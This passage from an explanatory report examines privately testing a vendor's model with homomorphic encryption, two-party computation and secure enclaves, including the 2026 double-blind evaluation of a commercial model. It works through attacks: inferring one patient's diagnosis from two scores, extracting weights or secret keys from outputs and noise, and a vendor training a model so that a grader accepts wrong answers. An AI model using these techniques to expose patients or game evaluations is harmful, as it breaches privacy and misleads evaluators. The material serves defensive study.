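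The hospital's doctors could read the answers and grade them. This is the most flexible method, but the hospital would see everything the model wrote, and the vendor would have to trust the hospital's count. To reveal only the score, the two sides would need a grader inside the joint computation, most likely a second language model. It would take the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, still encrypted or in shares, and produce a hidden 1 or 0 for each answer. The 2PC could add these up as before. Rajore and colleagues define accuracy by an equality test but note that the same methods can compute other functions of the model's output. Neither their paper nor the HE and 2PC papers whose timings are given above report running such a grader.

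For each question, the grader would add at least one pass through another large network, over a longer text than the question. If the grader were as large as Llama-3-8B and everything fitted into 128 tokens, one pass would take another 94.5 seconds on one card at the rate reported by You and colleagues.

Generating the answer would usually take longer than grading it. A language model produces one token at a time, and each depends on those before it, so a 100-token answer needs 100 passes through the model. *From Models to Services* cites PUMA, a protocol for three servers, which needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. The two sides would also have to run the maximum number of passes for every answer, because stopping early would reveal the answer's length.

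A grader also makes mistakes. If it accepts a share s of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, a model with true accuracy a gets the score

m = a·s + (1 − a)·f

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.78, and one that is right half the time scores 0.525. The grader thus shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 25.5. The hospital can estimate s and f by having doctors grade a sample of other answers, and then correct the score:

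a = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the better model, this gives 0.68/0.85 = 0.80. The correction fails if the vendor trains its model to write wrong answers that this grader accepts. The hospital could keep the grader secret, but the joint computation would then also have to hide the grader's weights from the vendor.

### The double-blind evaluation of 2026

An enclave avoids most of this overhead. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported using one to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a large commercial model, on secret questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the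 tests.

Both sides first had to check that the enclave was genuine. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip signs a report listing the hashes. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. Each side also supplies a new random number that must appear in the signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

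That is enough if both sides can read all the software. But a model owner also wants to hide parts of the code that runs its model, and hidden code might copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, while the software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and nothing that can send data over a network.

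The full procedure is as follows:

1. The model owner and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts the enclave. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special rights.
2. Both sides request the signed hashes and check them.
3. If their programs have to work together closely, each side can upload a mock model or benchmark for the other to practise on.
4. The model owner uploads its weights and code, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code. Either side may black out parts of its code.
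5. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

For AVERI's test, the enclave consisted of an Intel processor and an H100 graphics card in Google's cloud. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered dangerous weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the model's responses, which its staff then graded. The test therefore measured how safely the model responded, and AVERI saw every response as well as the final result.

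According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or responses. Trask and colleagues publish no scores. They put the extra computing time at less than 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than a measurement of their own. The figure is plausible, since TRUCE reports a 1% increase for Llama2-7B on the same type of GPU.

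Two compromises weakened the protection. Rewriting the model's code to use only open-source functions would have taken Google a large engineering effort, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. Google also supplied both the model and the computers, and the evaluators relied on its services to sign and verify the report about the enclave, which was part of the evidence that the computers were safe.

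In an earlier pilot in 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither needed to be kept secret. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. A common standard for such tests would therefore help more than faster chips.

### Choosing between enclaves and cryptography

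An enclave is fast and hides the model's architecture, which 2PC reveals. It can also run a grader next to the model at ordinary speed and release only the score. Its signed report shows which program ran, whereas the HE and 2PC systems for language models in the table assume that the model owner follows the protocol. But the weights are loaded after the enclave starts, so a buyer still needs a cryptographic commitment to them to check that the vendor delivers the model that was tested.

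Enclaves protect the model and the test set only if the chip keeps data and keys secret. Researchers have repeatedly extracted one or the other from several manufacturers' enclaves. Some observed side effects of the computation, such as how long memory accesses took. Others had physical access to the machine and attached equipment to its memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with updates, but physical attacks are harder to prevent.

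A stolen signing key does the most damage, because whoever has it can make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave, and the other side may then send its test set or weights to the attacker. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to break an enclave. That is true only as long as the cloud company, which houses the machines, cannot carry out a physical attack alone.

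Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, exclude side-channel, physical and supply-chain attacks from their security analysis, as they say is standard for such systems. Their design combines an enclave with masks. The client's text stays in the enclave, and the weights W stay on an ordinary graphics card outside it. The enclave adds a mask M to its values E, the card multiplies the sum by the weights, and the enclave removes the mask:

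(E + M)·W − M·W = E·W

The enclave needs the product M·W but must not have access to W. It therefore builds every mask from a few fixed rows of numbers, whose products with W the card has calculated in advance. But the card's owner also knows these rows and can use them to learn something about the hidden values. Suppose the hidden values are (3, 5), the only fixed row is (1, 2) and the enclave secretly multiplies it by 7. The mask is (7, 14), and the card receives (10, 19). The mask cancels out when the owner calculates 2 × 10 − 19 = 1, which reveals that twice the first hidden value minus the second is 1. With more fixed rows, the owner can learn less this way, but the rows' products with W reveal more about the weights to the enclave.

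With cryptography, each side can keep its secrets on its own computers, and a flaw in the other side's chips does not expose them. The protection lasts only as long as nobody solves the underlying mathematical problems, such as Ring-LWE for HE. The fastest 2PC systems also reintroduce a trusted party, the dealer.

For a small image classifier, cryptography is practical, and the hospital has little reason to trust a chip maker instead. The hospital could also use cryptography to test a language model with 8 billion weights on multiple-choice questions, if it has a few graphics cards and can wait a day. For a much larger model, or one that writes long answers, only an enclave is practical. The hospital should then rent the enclave from a cloud company with no stake in the sale, because whoever runs the data center is in the best position to attack the machine.

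## What the score and the protocol still reveal

The hospital and the vendor run a private test because they want a score, so no protocol or enclave can keep that score secret. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that HE protects data only while they stay encrypted. Anyone who receives a decrypted result can analyse it.

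### What a vendor can learn from scores

With n test items, the number of correct predictions can be anything from 0 to n, so an exact score carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 scans. It usually carries less. If the vendor already expects an accuracy near 0.912, the count will almost certainly fall between 890 and 935, and learning it adds only about 5 bits. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit.

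By comparison, 1,000 diagnoses of "healthy" or "ill" can hold 1,000 bits. To work out all of them, a vendor would need at least 101 exact scores or 1,000 pass-or-fail answers. But the vendor can choose what each run counts, because the score is the number of hidden scans that the submitted model labels correctly. For example, a "model" that calls everyone ill reveals the number of ill patients in a single run.

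Two runs can be enough to learn one patient's diagnosis. Suppose the vendor has a copy of Carla's scan from another source. It submits a model that calls Carla ill, and the count of correct answers is 912. Then it submits the same model, changed only to call this exact scan healthy. If the count falls to 911, Carla is in the test set and is ill. If it rises to 913, she is in the test set and is healthy. If it stays at 912, her scan isn't there. Both scores look normal, so the hospital has no reason to be suspicious.

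Buchsbaum and colleagues warn that vendors can pool their models and scores to learn about the test set. The hospital therefore has to limit the total number of runs on a test set, since a per-vendor limit fails if vendors collude.

Rounding the score to the nearest percent helps only a little. All three of Carla's possible counts round to 91%, but the vendor can change its answers on other scans until the count is 914, where one more correct answer raises the rounded score to 92%. The same trick works near the pass mark if the hospital announces only pass or fail.

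Random noise guarantees a limit on how much a score reveals about any one record, which is why the Threshold algorithm of 2018 uses it. For a single score, the two sides can add Laplace noise with scale 1/ε to the count of correct answers. With ε = 0.5, one patient's record can change the probability of any published score by a factor of at most 1.65. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 answers, or 0.28 percentage points on 1,000 scans, which is small compared with the 4.3-point margin from having only 1,000 scans. The two sides have to generate the noise jointly inside the 2PC, because anyone who knew it could subtract it.

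Repeated runs weaken the privacy guarantee because the values of ε for all results from the same data add up, a rule that Yıldırım and colleagues call sequential composition. If the hospital wants to publish 20 scores and keep the total at 0.5, each score gets an ε of only 0.025. The standard deviation then rises to 57 answers, or 5.7 points.

In *Holding Secrets Accountable*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) present Arc, a system for auditing models that run under 2PC and similar protocols. Its definition of secrecy excludes whatever someone can infer from the audit's output, so they advise choosing audit functions with care. Arc accepts only requests about predictions the system actually made. A hospital could adopt a similar rule and test only models that the vendor has committed to selling, which would make it harder for the vendor to test one-off variants like the one for Carla's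 scan.

Arc also identifies any party that quits during an audit. If a vendor breaks off a run, the hospital should still count it towards the limit, because the vendor may already have received the score.

### What a verifier can learn about the model

In the 2020 purchase protocol and the chest X-ray study, the hospital's side saw the model's outputs for every scan. For a linear model, a few outputs are enough to find all the weights. Take the two-score model from the section on encrypted predictions:

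healthy = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4

ill = −x₁ + 2x₂

The hospital submits (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The "healthy" scores are 4, 6 and 3. The first score is the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1. In the same way, the "ill" scores of 0, −1 and 2 give the weights −1 and 2.

A linear model with d features has d weights and one constant for each class, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to recover them all. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, that is 785 queries. The number of classes makes no difference because each query returns a score for every class. The hospital can use ordinary images if they are varied enough to give 785 independent equations. If some corner pixels are black in every image, their weights remain unknown, but those weights don't affect the prediction for any image where those pixels are black.

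Amorós and colleagues advise sellers who allow k queries to use far more than k + 1 features in a two-class logistic regression, and far more than c(k + 1) in one with c classes. The c-class threshold is higher than the algebra requires. For neural networks, they suggest more than 100 weights per query, citing experiments that Tramèr and colleagues published in 2016.

By this rule, a network needs over 100,000 weights to withstand a test with 1,000 scans. The CryptoNets digit network has about 86,000, so it falls short. The chest X-ray network has 7 million weights and was tested on 1,149 images, so it passes easily. The algebra for linear models will always hold, but the threshold for neural networks is a rule of thumb based on attacks from 2016. A better attack could still recover the weights of a network that meets it, or a buyer could train an approximate copy without recovering them.

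Limiting queries also makes the test less precise. With only 100 queries, the measured accuracy of a linear digit classifier would have a margin of error of 13.6 percentage points. It is better to show the hospital less about each item. The table gives the maximum information from 1,000 items, assuming ten classes and 20-bit scores. The last column gives the minimum number of items needed to determine a linear digit classifier with 7,850 20-bit weights (157,000 bits in total).

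| What the verifier sees | Most it can learn from 1,000 items | Least it needs for all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| All class scores | 200,000 bits | 785 items |
| Predicted labels | 3,322 bits | 47,000 items |
| Right or wrong for each item | 1,000 bits | 157,000 items |
| Number correct | 10 bits | 15,800 tests of 1,000 items |
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 157,000 tests of 1,000 items |

Apart from the first row, these are lower limits from counting bits, and a real attack would need more. With only two classes, a hospital that sees whether each prediction is right can work out the predicted label, because it knows the true one. With ten classes, a wrong prediction leaves nine possible labels.

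A dishonest hospital can still work out from the total whether the model was right on particular images. It picks nine images and enters the first once, the second twice, the third four times and so on, up to 256 copies of the ninth. These fill 511 of the 1,000 places. It fills the rest with images given a label that doesn't exist, so the model is always marked wrong on them. If the total is 300, which is 256 + 32 + 8 + 4, the model was right on the ninth, sixth, fourth and third images and wrong on the other five. The vendor can't detect the copies because every encryption of the same image looks different.

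Even so, the hospital learns only nine bits, and could learn at most ten however it arranged the test set. A vendor that reveals only the total and allows one test therefore faces little risk of extraction. Revealing only the total requires extra 2PC after the predictions, which takes about 32 MB for 1,000 scans.

### What the protocol reveals about the model and the test

When the whole model runs in 2PC, the hospital sees the model's architecture. Amorós and colleagues note that this makes extraction easier, since a buyer who knows the layers only has to find the weights.

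With HE alone, the hospital sees much less, but the encryption parameters hint at how many multiplications in a row the model needs. Parameters with room for ten suggest a model that needs nearly that many. The vendor can hide this number by using larger parameters than necessary, but in Buchanan and Ali's measurements, predictions were about 2.4 times slower with room for seven levels than with room for one.

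The vendor learns the number of test items. The hospital can disguise this number by adding dummy items with a label that doesn't exist. In HE, they add no overhead if they fit into empty slots. In the 2PC, each adds about 32 kB. But with dummy items included, the vendor can't convert the total into an accuracy or check that the pass mark is the one they agreed on.

HE and 2PC carry out the same operations whatever the scans contain, so the running time depends on the size of the model but not on the patients' data. The hospital can therefore learn something about the model's size from how long the vendor takes to reply. The vendor can hide the size by always replying after a fixed time, such as 24 hours, but the hospital then waits longer.

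### Noise that depends on the weights

The noise in the ciphertexts that the vendor returns can also leak the weights. A scheme that prevents this has "circuit privacy", and Amorós and colleagues point out that the usual HE schemes lack it.

In the simplified scheme from the beginning, a ciphertext stores an integer m as 1,000 × m plus a small error. Suppose the hospital encrypts 3 as 3,004 and 5 as 4,998. The vendor's secret weights are 2 and 3, so it computes

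2 × 3,004 + 3 × 4,998 = 21,002

The hospital decrypts 21, which gives it one equation in two unknown weights, 3w₁ + 5w₂ = 21. It also sees the remaining error, 2. Since it chose the original errors, 4 and −2, it has a second equation, 4w₁ − 2w₂ = 2. Solving the two equations gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3.

The masks in the mask-and-compare protocol do not prevent this. A mask changes the 21 to another number but leaves the error at 2, so the hospital still gets the second equation.

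The remedy is noise flooding, in which the vendor adds a random number between −400 and 400 to the result before returning it. If that number is 317, the hospital receives 21,319. This still decrypts to 21, but the error of 319 reveals almost nothing about the weights. Weights that produced an error of −5 instead of 2 could have led to 794 of the same 801 possible results, so the hospital could tell the two cases apart less than 1% of the time.

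For a real sale, 1% is too much. To lower it to about one in a trillion, the flood has to be about a trillion times larger than the original error. This takes up 40 more bits of the modulus, as much as one multiplication uses at a common setting. Of the parameter sets that Ke and colleagues list, the one with a 108-bit modulus would allow one multiplication instead of two, and the one with 437 bits would allow nine instead of ten. Under CKKS, the added noise also stays in the decrypted scores, so the vendor has to store them with more digits to keep them accurate. Bootstrapping the results can also hide the weights, but it is slow.

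### Decrypted results that expose the key

The hospital faces a similar danger if it shows decrypted results to the vendor. Suppose its secret key is s = 23 and it calculates modulo 101. A ciphertext is a pair (a, b), where a is random and

b = v + e − a·s

Here v is the value and e is the small error. With a = 10 and v + e = 5, b is 5 − 230, which reduces to 78. To decrypt, the hospital adds a·s to b and gets 5 again. BFV then rounds the error away, but CKKS leaves it in the result.

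If the hospital shows the vendor this exact 5, the vendor can calculate a·s = 5 − 78, which reduces to 28. Since a is 10, the secret key s is the number whose product with 10 also reduces to 28, which is 23. Real keys have thousands of coefficients, but one CKKS ciphertext also supplies thousands of equations. With the key, the vendor could decrypt every scan it has kept.

Under the 2020 purchase protocol, if the vendor delivers a different model from the one it tested with the hospital, the hospital's evidence is the decrypted predictions from that test. Publishing them exactly could expose its patients' scans. The hospital should publish only the predicted labels, or first add enough random noise to the scores, though the noise makes them less precise as evidence.

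Exact schemes such as BFV have a related weakness. Suppose the vendor has a ciphertext of 0 with an unknown error, in the scheme that stores m as 1,000 × m. The vendor adds copies of it together, and the hospital decrypts the sum of 124 copies as 0 but the sum of 125 copies as 1. The combined error therefore reached 500 at 125 copies, so the original error was 4. Once the vendor knows enough errors, it can solve for the key.

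*On the practical CPAD security of FHE* reports attacks that recovered full keys from exact schemes in several widely used libraries, including SEAL, OpenFHE and Lattigo, in a few minutes to a little over an hour. The attacker made only requests that the formal security definition allows. HElib's version of BGV resisted the attacks because it tracks an upper limit on the noise.

In a private accuracy test, a malicious vendor could send back ciphertexts that are close to failing decryption and watch how the score changes. Each score gives the vendor at most ten bits of information, so the attack would be slow. The hospital can slow it further by generating new keys for every test, but it must then send a new set of large public keys each time.

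Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, found a leak of this type in another encryption scheme, where a single "accept" bit revealed whether the decryption noise was above a threshold. They used AI agents to search for attacks and broke eight published constructions. In every case the flaw was in how the designers had used the underlying mathematical problem, which remained hard. A protocol that combines HE, masks and 2PC can fail in the same way, so the two sides need a security proof for the whole protocol, not only for its parts.

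### The assumption behind the encryption

Without the decrypted result, the vendor knows a and b but neither v nor e. CKKS, BFV and a third common scheme, TFHE, all rely on the Ring-LWE assumption, which is that the vendor can't find s or learn anything about v from a and b. Here a, b, s and e are polynomials with n coefficients modulo a large number q.

Nobody has proved that Ring-LWE is hard, so designers estimate how long the fastest known attack would take, as Zama's *Estimating the Security of Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* explains. They then choose the polynomial length n and the modulus q to make that attack impractical. Since a larger modulus weakens the encryption, the *Homomorphic Encryption Standard*, which researchers and companies adopted in 2018, lists the largest safe modulus for each polynomial length. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, from 2024,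 has newer tables.

At the usual level, "128-bit security", every known attack should take more than 2¹²⁸ operations. Slides on the 2024 tables, titled *security guidelines*, put the cost of the main type of attack at

8d × 2^(0.292β + 16.4)

where d is the dimension of the lattice, the grid of points in which the attacker searches for the key, and β is the size of the blocks that the attacker has to solve. For d = 131,072, the cost reaches 2¹²⁸ when β is about 314. For a quantum computer, the formula has 0.265 in place of 0.292, which lowers the cost to about 2¹²⁰.

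Taekyung Kim used a standard estimation program to calculate the largest modulus, in bits, for two lengths that deep networks need:

| Coefficients | 128-bit security | 192-bit security | 256-bit security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1,750 | 1,199 | 929 |
| 131,072 | 3,523 | 2,411 | 1,867 |

If each multiplication uses 40 bits, the shorter polynomials allow 43 multiplications in a row at 128-bit security but only 29 at 192-bit security. At the higher level, a vendor whose model needs 43 would have to bootstrap more often or double the polynomial length, which at least doubles the work for every operation. These figures are for keys whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Systems with bootstrapping often use keys that are mostly zeros, which need separate estimates because attackers can exploit the zeros.

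### The attacks of November 2026

Two new attacks on Ring-LWE appeared in November 2026. According to CIRG, Anthropic's quantum algorithm runs in time n^O(log n), whereas the time for earlier attacks grows exponentially with n. If we ignore the constants, the new running time is n^(log₂ n), which is 2²⁵⁶ for n = 65,536 and 2²⁸⁹ for n = 131,072. Doubling n therefore adds only 33 to the exponent, while exponential growth would double the exponent.

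*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers in theory, but in practice the constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current US standards.

HE is more exposed to this kind of attack than those standards in that it uses longer polynomials. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the attack gives an advantage only at extremely large lengths, and that the standards use polynomials with only 256, 512 or 1,024 coefficients. HE uses the same kind of polynomials with 4,096 to 131,072 coefficients, and its designers usually lengthen them to increase security. The attack may still be impractical at those lengths, because the modulus and the size of the errors also matter a great deal,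 and CIRG gives no estimate for HE.

The other attack runs on ordinary computers. It builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with Smart's prompting, first applies the attack to Ring-LWE with keys made of zeros and ones. The attack's running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially, but it would overtake existing attacks only at astronomical sizes.

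The parameter tables predate both attacks. The *Security Guidelines* page of HomomorphicEncryption.org, the community behind the 2018 standard, describes the 2024 tables as more up to date than the originals. CIRG proposes no new values for HE. For the US standards, Ryan recommends no immediate change, while CIRG advises users to choose the highest security level their application can support. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls for parameters that can withstand further advances by AI. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells HE products.

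For a carmaker whose test images lose their value within a few years, the 128-bit settings in the 2024 tables are a reasonable choice. A hospital has more reason to use 192 or 256 bits, although longer polynomials would add less protection against an improved version of the quantum attack than designers used to expect. Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on LWE without the ring structure, which the new attack doesn't affect but which needs larger keys. The change would make HE especially inefficient, because the ring structure lets one ciphertext hold thousands of values. The hospital can also remove names and other identifying details from the scans before encrypting them, so that a vendor who breaks the encryption decades later would find it harder to tell whose scans they are.
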